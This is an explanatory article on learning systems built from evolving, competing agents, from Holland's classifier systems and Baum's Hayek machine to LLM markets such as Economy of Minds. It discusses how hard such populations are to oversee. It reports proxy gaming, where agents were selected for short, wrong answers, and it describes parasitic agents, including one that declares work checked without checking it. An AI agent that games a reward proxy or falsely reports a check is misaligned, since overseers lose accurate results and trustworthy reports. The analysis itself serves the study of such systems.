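# Learning systems made of evolving, competing specialist agents, and the problem of overseeing them

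## What an evolving population of specialist agents is

An evolving population of specialist agents is a learning system made of many small parts that compete to act. The system makes altered copies of the parts that do well and deletes the ones that do badly, so its behaviour changes as its parts are replaced. Computer scientists have built such systems since the 1970s, at first from short if-then rules and more recently from large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can operate software tools.

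*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest of these systems, a group of LLM agents that answers questions about company finances. The group has four tools: a search of official company filings, a web search, a web page reader and a lookup over stored documents. Each agent can use only one tool, so none can do the research alone. All the agents run on the same model, which never changes. They differ in their prompts, the written instructions that state when an agent should wake up and what it should do. At every step, the agents whose wake-up condition fits the state of the work bid for the turn, and the highest bidder acts. An artificial currency changes hands along the way, and a good final answer brings in new currency.

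Every so often the program deducts rent from each agent's balance. It deletes agents whose balance has fallen below zero and replaces them by having the model either write a variation on the richest agent's prompt or amend a bankrupt agent's prompt to correct what went wrong. "Bid", "rent" and "bankrupt" are bookkeeping terms. The program fixes each agent's bid when the agent first competes, and the scheme works whether or not any agent wants money. After 30 training questions, the group's score had risen from 45% to 60%, a gain of about three questions on a 20-question test set.

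### The basic terms

A sub-agent is one member of such a system. It can be a rule, a program, a prompted model or a trained network, and it can take control for a step or a task. The agent that searches company filings is a sub-agent. It is also a specialist, because it acts, or succeeds, in only some of the situations the system encounters. The population is all the sub-agents present at one time, which together produce the system's behaviour. A generation is the period between two rounds of removal and reproduction.

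A lineage is a sub-agent together with its ancestors and descendants. Qi and colleagues followed one in a version of their system that answers scientific questions. Its first member, whose role was to carry out derivations, had a prompt of four general instructions. Its descendant five copies later had eight instructions, including one to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns before starting the mathematics.

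Fitness, as in biology, is the number of descendants a sub-agent actually leaves, which can differ from how useful the sub-agent is. Even in the finance system, a bankrupt agent may leave an amended copy of itself, so failure does not always end a lineage. Selection is the unequal survival and copying of sub-agents that differ in the traits they pass on.

The remaining two terms are the designers' objective and the proxy. The objective is what the designers want the whole system to achieve, such as sound financial research. A program can only count something measurable, so it uses a proxy for the objective, such as a grade on the final answer or an account balance. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty LLM agents and paid 100 units for any answer,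 right or wrong. In one market they fined each wrong answer 500 units. In the other they ignored mistakes and charged one unit per token, the fragment of a word in which a model writes. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second, where the fit agents were those that wrote little and got the sum wrong. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that models do worse at it when they write less, so the experiment demonstrates that the gap can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

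### Competition within a generation, selection across generations

These systems run two loops at different speeds. The faster loop is within-generation competition, in which sub-agents compete for control, reward or resources before the system removes or copies any of them. In the finance example, a contest at every step of every question determines which of the existing agents acts.

The slow loop changes which agents are in the population. Pilgrim and colleagues take its requirements from the biologist Richard Lewontin: members must vary, offspring must resemble parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. To see what happens without the last requirement, they ran a third, neutral set of populations in which the program deleted two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs the change was not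 statistically significant, but it raises the possibility that the rewriting step has a bias of its own, which an observer could mistake for selection. An average of 6.7 founding lineages survived in the neutral runs, compared with 1.3 under the charge per token, where eight of the ten final populations each descended from a single founder. An average of 5.1 survived in the accuracy market, much closer to the neutral figure, but that market also replaced far fewer agents per round.

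Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as nested, with a slow outer process such as death or bankruptcy constraining a faster inner one that may be misguided. He uses corporations to show what goes wrong when part of the evolutionary process is missing. Corporations vary and go bankrupt, but a successful one cannot copy itself faithfully, so he argues that corporations as a class hardly evolve.

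Each loop can run without the other. When Qi and colleagues test their system, they freeze the population, so auctions still decide who acts but payments, rent, deletions and births all stop. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, only the slow loop runs. All twenty agents answer the same question every round and none takes a turn away from another, so there is selection but no contest for control and no division of labour. A system falls fully within this subject only when both loops run, because each then affects the other. The contests determine which sub-agents earn enough to survive and multiply, and the newcomers alter the next contests. Designers could test a fixed set of members once if only the fast loop ran, and could judge each member by its own work if only the slow loop ran.

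### Designs that look similar

Many multi-agent systems have a central planner, or orchestrator, that creates the agents, assigns their roles and routes the work. Qi and colleagues put Hong, Zhuge, Chen and colleagues' *MetaGPT* (2023), a framework for teams of LLM agents, in this group. The specialists in such a team may be excellent, but they hold their roles because someone assigned them. Systems without a planner can also lack selection. In multi-agent debate, which Qi and colleagues used as a comparison, several agents exchange arguments over an answer, but no agent goes bankrupt or leaves offspring.

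A mixture of experts is harder to distinguish from an evolving population of agents, since it also contains specialists and a mechanism for choosing among them. It is a neural network with several sub-networks, the experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights of the experts and the router together, each in the direction (the gradient) that reduces one shared measure of error. The experts can end up with different strengths, but no expert has its own account, and none is removed or copied because of how it performed against the others.

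Ordinary evolutionary search also removes some members and copies others, but its members usually don't need to work together. In an example from QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems*, a program breeds 60 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate over many rounds. Each strategy is a string of 70 ones and zeros and plays the entire game by itself. After 80 generations, the program returns the highest-scoring string and discards the rest. Discarding 59 of the 60 agents in a finance population would leave most of the tools with no agent to operate them.

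### From classifier systems to language models

Marvin Minsky's 1980s book *The Society of Mind* popularized the idea that intelligence might arise from many simple agents with no central reasoner. John Holland of the University of Michigan, who also invented the genetic algorithm (the kind of search in the prisoner's dilemma example), had already developed a way to evolve such a society. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), Holland set out the learning classifier system in 1976 and built the first one, CS-1, with Judith Reitman in 1978. Its members were rules, or "classifiers", with conditions made of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches anything, so 1#1 fits both 111 and 101. CS-1 learned to find its way through a maze of seven locations. Bull notes that breeding tended to fill the population with copies of one general rule, which explains why Holland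 and Reitman bred the rules for the two possible moves separately to keep both kinds alive.

In 1980 Holland revised the design to give each rule a single number, its strength. A rule's strength rose when it earned reward or when later rules passed strength back to it for having acted before them. Strength influenced both which rules acted and which ones bred.

Around this time, the field divided over what the unit of competition should be. *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the Michigan style as one in which each individual is a single rule and all the rules in the population together form the solution. In the Pittsburgh style, each individual is an entire rule set. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) explains that the names refer to Holland's university and the one where Smith and De Jong did their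 work. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares a Michigan system to a firm that promotes good employees and dismisses bad ones, and a Pittsburgh system to customers choosing between whole firms, so that the badly run ones close.

Demski traces the split to credit assignment, the problem of turning feedback on the whole system's result into reward or blame for individual sub-agents. Holland's payments did this imperfectly and left room for parasites, rules that collected income without contributing. The Pittsburgh camp avoided the problem by keeping or discarding each rule set as a whole. Demski says this gave up Holland's goal of a system that learns continuously while it acts, because scoring whole rule sets is closer to running a series of separate trials. Economy of Minds is Michigan-style in this sense, so it faces the same difficulties with payments that Holland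 did.

Two other methods then took over credit assignment. Backpropagation works backwards through a neural network and calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error. Q-learning estimates how valuable each action is in each state, using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state, so it can learn in the middle of a task. Demski holds that these methods made the Michigan and Pittsburgh dispute obsolete. Bull gives a different but compatible reason for the decline: Holland's full system was complicated, and people who built it struggled to get the behaviour he had envisaged.

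Work on classifier systems continued. In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, which rates a rule by how accurately it predicts its payoff, regardless of the payoff's size. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes this rating as relative to the rule's niche, the set of situations in which it applies, so a rule for a low-payoff situation need not lose out to one for a high-payoff situation. Bull credits XCS with a revival, particularly in data mining. In the same decade Eric Baum developed the Hayek machine, an artificial economy in which agents buy the right to act from one another. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* reports a later reimplementation. Neural networks nevertheless drew most of the field's attention. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) trace this line from Holland to Baum in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*.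 They call the market approach underexplored and argue that language models give a reason to return to it.

The return had started two years earlier with a proposal in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu, Faccio and colleagues, 2023) for an "Economy of Minds", in which language models would earn money, pay rent and disappear if they went bankrupt. Qi and colleagues later built a system under that name. Language models changed the old design in two ways. A sub-agent can now be a page of English instructions instead of the string of symbols Holland used. The copying step also no longer has to alter symbols at random, since a model can read an account of a failure and write a correction.

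| System | What competes | What offspring inherit | What sets fitness | Do the members specialise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland's classifier system (1980) | Single if-then rules | Parts of two parent rules, with mutations | Strength, from outside reward and other rules' payments | Yes in intention; builders found it hard to achieve |
| Pittsburgh-style systems (from 1980) | Whole rule sets | The rule set, with changes | The set's overall performance | The competing sets do not; rules inside a set can |
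| XCS (1995) | Single rules | The rule, with changes | Accuracy of payoff prediction within a niche | Yes |
| Hayek machine (1990s) | Agents with a rule, an action and a bid | The parent's rule, with changes | Wealth; rich agents may create children | Yes |
| Economy of Minds (2026) | Prompted LLM agents | The prompt, rewritten by a model | Mainly wealth, from task reward and other agents' bids | Yes; designers assign a tool or role at the start |
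| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets (2026) | Prompted LLM agents | The prompt, rewritten by a model | Profit under the experimenters' payment rule | No; all answer the same question |

The fitness column is the most directly relevant to control. In Holland's system, the Hayek machine, and Economy of Minds, sub-agents receive part of their income from other sub-agents. The designers write the payment rule and choose the outside reward, but the sub-agents' interactions determine much of who gets paid.

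### What there is to oversee

Oversight of an AI system normally begins with a fixed model that testers can examine before release and again afterwards. In both of the 2026 systems the model is fixed, but testing it alone would reveal none of the change, which occurs in the prompts and in the mix of agents that carry them. Reading the prompts helps for a while, until new ones replace them. Under the charge per token in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, an average of 68.5 prompts passed through the 20 places in a run of 25 rounds. An inspector who approved the first 20 would have read fewer than a third of the prompts that were eventually used.

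Inspecting every new agent would deal with turnover but take extra work, and it might still miss properties of the population that can't be inferred from testing its members individually. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that every agent may satisfy a safety requirement while competition moves the population towards unsafe behaviour, because agents that do less safety checking outperform the rest. For safety, this is an argument from incentives. The arithmetic markets show the same kind of movement for accuracy, in agents that had no memory and never learned the payment rule. If the members keep changing, and judging each one correctly may not be enough to judge the whole, an overseer first has to decide what to oversee: the current members, their lineages, or the rules for paying, deleting and copying them.

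## How agents compete for control and get paid

The payment rule is the shortest thing an overseer could inspect in an evolving population. In Economy of Minds, it takes one subtraction and two additions per step. Its consequences take longer to work out because each agent's income depends on the next agent's bid.

### One round, step by step

In Economy of Minds, each round begins with a check of which agents may bid. The program gives the model the current state of the work and an agent's wake-up prompt, and the agent is eligible if the model outputs yes. If no agent is eligible, the task ends or the step passes without an action. On some tasks, Qi and colleagues also restrict eligibility by hand, so the market doesn't fully determine the order of work. For scientific questions, they bar two agents with the same role from acting in a row. In a programming task, only agents whose role is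 to submit the finished program may bid near the end.

The eligible agent with the highest bid acts, and the program breaks ties at random. When an agent first competes, the program fixes its bid at the highest rival bid at that step plus a small premium. A newcomer therefore always wins its first auction, so the system tries it at least once.

Then the program updates two balances:

- the winner's balance falls by its bid and rises by any reward from the task;
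- the previous winner's balance rises by the same bid.

The first winner in a task has no predecessor to pay, so it pays "the house", and the money leaves the system. If any agent has run out of money by the end of a training task, the program deletes it, restores the other agents' balances and replays the task, up to a fixed number of tries. An agent therefore keeps its profit only from a run in which no agent went bankrupt.

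This backward payment is Holland's bucket brigade, named after a line of people passing buckets of water. In Holland's version, a rule's bid was a fraction of its strength, so a rule that had earned more bid more. Many rules could be active in the same step, and they usually shared the reward, so parasitic rules could collect reward without helping to earn it.

Baum's Hayek machine auctions the right to act to one agent at a time. It is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices carry knowledge no central planner could gather. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which each agent is a small computer program. Before each auction, every agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the current situation and produces a number, in effect an estimate of how valuable the resulting situation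 would be. It bids that number, or its entire wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, carries out its actions for real, and collects any reward plus the next winner's bid. Each agent also pays a tiny tax on every instruction it executes.

The two modern descendants of Holland's scheme set bids differently. A Hayek agent calculates a new bid for each situation. An agent in Economy of Minds bids the same amount in every situation where it wakes up, and only the model's yes-or-no answer depends on the situation.

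### A worked example

Suppose a task takes two steps. Agent A bids 10, wins, and prepares a state from which the task can be finished. Agent B bids 20, wins, finishes the task and earns a reward of 50. A pays 10 to the house and receives 20 from B, which is its only income, so it nets 10. B pays 20 and receives 50, so it nets 30. Together they gain 40, which is the reward minus the opening bid.

B keeps three quarters of the gain only because no agent has bid against it. Since B is now rich, the program is likely to copy it. An imitator that bids 21 takes over B's turns and nets 29, while A now nets 11. If another imitator then bids 22, it nets 28 and A nets 12. The original B no longer wins anything, so rent gradually uses up its balance. Bidding can continue up to 49, where the winning bidder nets 1 and A nets 39. At 50 the winning bidder breaks even, and an imitator that bids 51 loses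 1 every time it wins, until it goes bankrupt. Competition has passed almost all of B's profit back to A, although no part of the program calculated how much A contributed.

A may not keep the money, because once the state it prepares sells for about 50, a copy of A can bid anything below 50 and still profit. Competition therefore pushes up the opening bid too. Eventually most of the money goes to the house, and the surviving agents earn just enough to cover their rent.

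Under Holland's rules, prices can reach similar levels without imitators. Suppose B bids one tenth of its strength, which starts at 200. After the first run its strength is 230, so it bids 23 in the second run and 25.7 in the third. Its bid keeps rising towards 50, and A's income rises with it. In Economy of Minds, bids rise only because new agents replace old ones.

Qi and colleagues turn the imitator argument into a theorem. In a given situation, the highest surviving bid ends up no higher than the value of the best available action, and below it by no more than the largest premium a newcomer can receive. The theorem assumes that the situation keeps recurring, that payoffs stay statistically the same over time, and that the rewriting step always has some chance of producing a nearly ideal agent. Steady payoffs are hard to achieve in a chain, because A's payoff is B's bid, which keeps changing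 as long as imitators of B keep arriving. Bids therefore have to settle at the end of the chain before they can settle further back.

Bids also have to be accurate in more than one situation. A second theorem compares the auction with an ideal coordinator that always picks the best agent. If every bid is within some error of the true value at every point in every task, the auction loses at most twice that error per step. In a three-step task with bids accurate to within 1 unit, the total loss is at most 6 units. But a fixed bid can't be that accurate if an agent's action is worth 50 on one question and 5 on another. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that bids match values only coarsely, because each bid averages over all the cases in which the agent wins.

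The payment rule also constrains the order in which agents can act. If A bids 10 and B, which acts next, bids only 5, A loses 5 on every task, even when B could do nothing without A. Baum and Durdanovic point out that a chain is stable only if each agent is followed, on average, by one with a higher bid. A human programmer would naturally give the highest bids to the rules that should act first, but those rules would go broke in this market. So some programs that a person could write in the agents' language can't survive in it.

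A record from the Hayek machine shows the payments in a real run. The task was a Rush Hour puzzle, in which the player slides cars on a six-by-six grid until one marked car can leave. Solving this one earned 13 units. The last column is calculated from the published bids. It excludes the tax and the share of profit that each agent pays its creator.

| Auction | Winning bid | Received afterwards | Net |
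|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.75 | 7.37 from the next winner | +0.62 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 9.21 from the next winner | +1.84 |
| 3 | 9.21 | 13.74 from the next winner | +4.53 |
| 4 | 13.74 | 13.85 from the next winner | +0.11 |
| 5 | 13.85 | 13.00 from the puzzle | −0.85 |

The same agent won the last two auctions and lost about 0.74 overall. It had overestimated what finishing was worth, but it survived because it made money on other puzzles. The bids rose as the solution came closer, whereas in failed attempts they stayed low throughout.

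### When the winner pays the second-highest bid

All the auctions so far are first-price auctions, in which the winner pays what it bid. A bidder therefore gains by bidding less than the turn is worth to it. If finishing the task is worth 50 to B and the best rival bids 21, B does best by bidding 22, but it has to guess the rival's bid.

In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. B can now bid its full 50, pay 21 and net 29. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price, but it could lose B a profitable turn. A bid of 60 would change the outcome only if a rival bid between 50 and 60, and then B would pay more than the turn was worth. Honest bidding, which means bidding the true value, is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any alternative whatever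 the rivals do.

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, applied this auction to agents that take turns on a task. They wanted to know when agents that each maximise their own profit would also produce the best behaviour for the whole system. Earlier work had proposed many schemes for updating bids, but as far as they knew, no one had proved that any of them would produce that behaviour while the agents were competing.

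The first result applies when each agent already has the correct value for a turn, which is the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. Q-learning estimates the same quantity. If these agents compete in a second-price auction, bidding that value is the unique dominant strategy and the best agent wins every turn.

In practice no one knows the correct values in advance, so Chang and colleagues let the market supply them. An agent's profit from winning becomes:

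profit = reward now + γ × next winning bid − second-highest current bid

Here γ is a discount factor, a number that can make later income count for less. The first two terms are what the turn is worth to the agent, and they now depend on other agents. If the next bidders offer too little for a well-prepared state, preparing it is worth little to the agent that does so, and that agent's best bid is low. Honest bidding is then only a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its bid as long as all the others bid the correct values. The result is stronger for tasks of limited length, because the last agent's value depends only on the outside reward and the other values can be worked out backwards from there.

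The second-price rule also creates money. In Chang and colleagues' design, the previous winner receives the full winning bid, but the current winner pays only the second-highest bid. If B bids 50 against a rival's 21, A receives 50 and B pays 21, so the system creates 29 units. To prevent this, they give every agent a clone that can do the same thing. B and its clone both value the turn at 50 and bid 50, so the winner pays what A receives. This also protects against market bubbles, in which agents pay high prices that no eventual reward supports. Of the implementations that Chang and colleagues compared, one that conserved credit this way performed best.

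The clones have the same effect as the imitators in the earlier example, since both leave B with no profit and give A the full value of its work. The theory still doesn't apply directly to Economy of Minds, because its agents can't adjust their bids and only bankruptcy and copying correct prices. Chang and colleagues' agents learn to adjust their bids for profit, so it makes sense to ask whether honest bidding would be their best choice. Even for agents that learn, proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't prove that learning will reach it.

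### What the Hayek machine achieved

Baum and Durdanovic's experiments with Blocks World are the best evidence that such a market can coordinate long sequences of agents. Each problem has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template, and the other three hold between them the same collection of colours in random order. The system must copy the template by moving blocks from the top of one stack to another, then declare that it is done. A correct declaration earns a reward equal to the height of the template. A wrong declaration or too many moves earns nothing, even if the system has made partial progress. The experimenters began with one-block problems and increased the size as the system improved.

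The best run solved almost 90% of problems with templates 200 blocks high, using three colours. Hundreds of agents acted one after another on such a problem. Training took about a week on a desktop computer of the time, and the trained population then solved new 200-block problems in a few seconds.

The best rival method, a neural network that Baum and Durdanovic trained to estimate the value of each position, solved problems of at most 8 blocks. Both the network and the Hayek machine's 200-block run used NumCorrect, a hand-written function that counts how many blocks, starting from the bottom, already match the template. Without it, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks and the network reached 4. The experimenters made the network's problem easier by telling it when the stack was complete, but its input covered only the top five blocks of each stack, a severe handicap on tall ones. The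 market did far better than the methods its inventors tried in the late 1990s, but the comparison gives little evidence about what a modern network could do.

Genetic programming is a closer comparison because Baum and Durdanovic gave it the same programming language as the Hayek agents. It evolves whole programs by selection, with no payments between parts. When the programs had to declare for themselves that they had finished, the best run solved 70% of three-block problems and 30% of four-block problems. Since the language was the same, the difference in results probably comes from dividing the work among agents and paying them separately.

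Most of the thousand or so agents in the trained population shuffled blocks in different ways and then tried to add some to the copy. Each of these agents bid roughly in proportion to the NumCorrect score it would reach. So at every step the machine simulated hundreds of possible rearrangements, and the highest bid identified the one that made the most progress. If the copy contained a wrong block low down, all of these agents would reach only low scores and bid little, so an agent that cleared blocks away could win with a modest constant bid.

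In one control experiment, the only change was that the machine drew the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, instead of always taking the highest bid. Stewart Wilson had proposed this method for a simple classifier system in 1994. These runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect. Baum and Durdanovic attribute this to a breach of ownership, because an agent that controls the situation can no longer keep control by outbidding the others. The lottery also impairs the search, since with hundreds of bidders the best proposal might win only slightly more often than a mediocre one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one the auction was essential to the machine's performance.

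Results on other problems were more modest. In one set-up, the machine learned to solve 80% of Rubik's Cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30, then stopped improving. Across all its runs it solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles, but a typical run could solve about five at a time, and the best run could solve nine. Genetic programming solved none of the original puzzles.

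### What Economy of Minds achieved

Qi and colleagues tested their system on five kinds of task: finance, competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark), open-ended scientific questions, designing an accelerator chip's computing schedule, and Cloudcast, a programming task in which agents reduce the cost of sending data between cloud providers. They deliberately limited each agent to one tool, one role or very short outputs.

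The comparison systems differed by task. Some used a single agent with the full set of tools. GEA lets fully equipped agents share experience and evolve without a market. OpenEvolve is a coding agent that improves a program over many rounds, and DOSA is a specialised chip-design method that uses no language model.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average; 15.9% before training | One unrestricted agent: 51.9% |
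| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1%; 4.2% before training | One unrestricted agent: 44.3% |
| Financial research | 60%; 45% before training | One unrestricted agent: 45%; GEA: 50%; debate: 50% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20% at best | GEA: 1.8% on average, 5% at best |
| Chip scheduling (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | One unrestricted agent: 43.1; DOSA: 80.2 |
| Cloudcast (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | OpenEvolve: 930; repeated tries by an unevolved group: 999 |

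The headline mathematics score of 57.0% comes from the best run. On average, the markets of restricted agents scored 43.9%, eight points below the 51.9% for one unrestricted agent using the same model. Qi and colleagues took the 51.9% figure from official reports instead of measuring it themselves. The markets still improved a great deal from their starting point of 15.9%, with agents limited to between 64 and 256 tokens per turn. This is evidence that training can make up for much of a handicap the designers imposed, but not that a market is a better way to use the model.

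Changing the payments had a moderate effect. The mean fell to 41.8% with ten times the rent, 39.0% with one-fifth of the rewards, and 40.9% with four times the rewards. The best runs' scores fell by more, to between 44% and 47%. All of these tests kept the auction, so they can't show what it contributed to the mathematics results.

On chip scheduling, most of the advantage over DOSA came simply from using a language model. One unrestricted agent lowered the score from 80.2 to 43.1, and the market reduced it by another 3.8. The scientific test had 20 questions, so the best scores of 20% and 5% represent four correct answers and one correct answer.

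Economy of Minds had its clearest lead on Cloudcast, where even its average cost over three attempts was far lower than that of the comparison systems. OpenEvolve ran for 300 iterations and Economy of Minds for 30 episodes, but these are not comparable units, because one episode could include more than twenty agent turns. The unevolved group had neither market selection nor prompts rewritten in response to failure, so its poor result can't be attributed to the lack of either one alone.

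### How much the auctions contribute

The finance task is the only one on which Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. In this ablation, exploration means revising the prompts of failed agents, and exploitation means creating variants of the prompts of rich ones.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
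| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One unrestricted agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean score by 4.5 points, which is less than one question on a 20-question test. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, or about five questions. A single run that gets about half of 20 questions right has a standard error of around 11 points. Averaging over runs reduces that uncertainty, but a 4.5-point difference is still weak evidence that the auctions helped. Without the auctions, the system's mean was still slightly above the unrestricted agent's score.

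The two versions without a prompt-writing step finished below the untrained population's score of 45%. Auctions and bankruptcies without a good supply of replacements may have done harm, possibly because each agent had only one tool, so a bankruptcy could leave that tool without a competent operator. The ablation doesn't test that explanation, but it suggests that most of the improvement on this task came from the model's ability to read about a failure and write better instructions.

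This differs greatly from the Hayek machine, where replacing the highest-bid rule with a lottery ruined performance. The way agents bid may explain the difference. Hayek agents started as random code, and their bids ranked hundreds of possible moves in the current situation. In the finance system, a capable model had already decided which agents were relevant before the auction began, and the auction then compared fixed numbers that did not depend on the question. If the wake-up prompts leave only one or two suitable agents, there is little left for the auction to decide.

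The auction could still matter indirectly, because its payments help determine which agents are rich enough to be copied. Qi and colleagues don't explain how the version without auctions chose the next agent, or whether its agents kept paying one another, so we can't tell how much of the 4.5-point difference came from choosing who acts and how much from assigning credit. They tried giving every agent the same constant bid, which turns the auction into a random draw among eligible agents. It also stops credit from flowing back, because an agent in the middle of a chain pays out exactly what it receives. They report that their fixed newcomer rule worked better than constant bids, bids written by the model, or bids set in proportion to wealth, but they give no scores for these alternatives.

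## Agents that profit without contributing

In the two-step example, every agent did useful work, so every payment went to a useful agent. But the payment rule doesn't test whether an agent is useful. Income depends on which agents were active and in what order, so an agent can earn money by being active at the right moment. A parasite is a sub-agent that earns reward or gets copied without improving the system's result.

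### An idle agent in Holland's system

Holland's bucket brigade lets rules that are active together share a payment. Suppose an idle agent, P, is active alongside A. P bids 1 and does nothing, while A bids 10 and prepares the state as before. If the program splits B's payment of 20 equally, A and P receive 10 each, so P gains 9 and A's profit falls from 10 to 0. Any rent will now bankrupt A. Without A, B can't finish the task, and P loses its income too.

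Selection speeds this up, since P earns more than A and is more likely to leave copies. With two idle agents, each share is 6.67, so A loses 3.33 per task while each idle agent still gains 5.67. Idle agents would keep making money until there were 19 of them. Competition among imitators of B doesn't solve the problem either. If it raises B's payment to 49, A still profits alongside one idle agent, but with four, A's share is 9.8 and it loses money again. Splitting the payment in proportion to bids would only slow the process, because idle agents would still profit until their bids added up to A's.

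An agent can even profit by doing damage. Suppose P acts alongside B at the last step and interferes, cutting the reward from 50 to 40. If they share the reward equally, P bids 1 and collects 20. Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a shared resource by users who each bear little of the harm.

B could in principle refuse to pay P. But Abram Demski points out in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that deciding whom to pay is a complex task, and that the members of a classifier system are tiny fragments of a thought process. Holland therefore needed a fixed payment rule.

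Parasites may not be the only reason Holland's systems rarely sustained long chains. *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (Smith, 2008) models each rule as a bidder that learns from its own sales, and finds that price changes become much weaker as they pass down a chain. A useful rule far from the reward could therefore be underpaid even without parasites.

### Ownership and conservation of money

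P does worse if B pays only the previous winner. To collect B's payment, P must win a turn between A and B. It has to outbid B by paying A 21, and it then sells control to B for 20. P loses 1 each time, and A earns 1 more than it did before P arrived.

This is the main idea of Baum's reply to Holland, although part of the reply is older. Chang and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with adding conservation of credit to the bucket brigade in 1987, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh credit Baum with strict property rights. Baum and Durdanovic combine the two in three conditions:

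- some agent owns everything that can earn a reward;
- agents trade only voluntarily;
- whatever one agent pays, another receives.

The Hayek machine's auction meets the first condition because only the winner can sell the situation or collect the reward. The current owner can also keep control by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

Payments between agents add up to zero, so the agents' total profit can rise only if more money comes in from outside. If no existing agent accepts a deal that loses it money, a newcomer's profit must come from a larger payment from outside, not from the other agents. This means the newcomer has improved the system's result, at least as the reward measures it.

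Both rules are necessary. The equal split in Holland's system conserved money, since B paid 20 and the other two agents received 20 in total, but P could still profit by taking a share of A's income without A's agreement. Conservation prevents a different abuse, in which agents create credit that no one has paid for.

The argument also assumes rational agents, but Hayek agents start as random code. Baum and Durdanovic expected bad bidders to lose their money to better ones until mostly sensible bidders remained. Until then, a newcomer can profit from another agent's mistakes without improving anything.

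Their experiments support both rules, though not equally well. For ownership, they measured how performance collapsed when a lottery replaced the highest-bid rule. For conservation, they report only observations. When they gave new agents money from outside, or when bugs created money, the population quickly came to exploit it and agents stopped cooperating on the problems. Money leaking out was also harmful. If the tax on computing was too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents, so their published procedure charges only a millionth of a unit per instruction.

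### Where a parasite can still earn a living

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) claims that a new agent can enter the market only if it has greater expected utility than its "direct competitors". This is a weak test for an agent that has no direct competitors.

Economy of Minds allows this situation. A newcomer with no eligible rival to outbid bids only the small premium. Suppose B's wake-up prompt requires it to wait until another agent has checked A's work. Without checking the work, P writes that it is correct. P is the only eligible agent after A, so it enters with a bid of 1, pays that to A, and receives 20 from B. The table compares the profits per task in this case with those in the earlier cases.

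| Arrangement | A | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idle agent | +10 | – | +30 |
| A and P split B's payment equally | 0 | +9 | +30 |
| B pays the previous winner; P must outbid B | +11 | −1 | +30 |
| B pays the previous winner; P has no eligible rival | −9 | +19 | +30 |

If A survives long enough, imitators of P will bid 2, then 3, and eventually close to 20, which passes the money back to A. Competition can remove P's profit this way, but the system still uses a turn on an empty check. The Hayek machine is less vulnerable to this problem because all its working agents can bid in every auction, so A could bid to keep control.

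Qi and colleagues prove that their market eventually bankrupts and removes "malicious" agents if payoffs are steady and agents regularly pay rent. They call an agent malicious if its bid exceeds its expected income by at least some fixed amount in every recurring situation where it can act. The fake checker earns far more than it bids, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also wouldn't cover a destructive agent with a low enough bid.

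A ring of agents that hand control to one another is harder to assess. Payments inside the ring cancel out, so Qi and colleagues count only what the ring receives in task rewards and payments from outsiders, and what it pays to outsiders or the house. Suppose two idle agents take control from A for 21, pass it between themselves at any price, and then sell it to B for 20. The ring loses 1, as P did alone. Qi and colleagues prove that a ring dies out if it loses money on average and every smaller group of its members that might survive would also lose money on average. Otherwise, they say, it may persist or even become a monopoly.

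The fake checker and B would form a profitable ring. They pay A 1 and collect a reward of 50, so together they gain 49 while A loses 9. They don't need to agree to cooperate, because B's wake-up condition and P's message are enough to keep the money moving between them.

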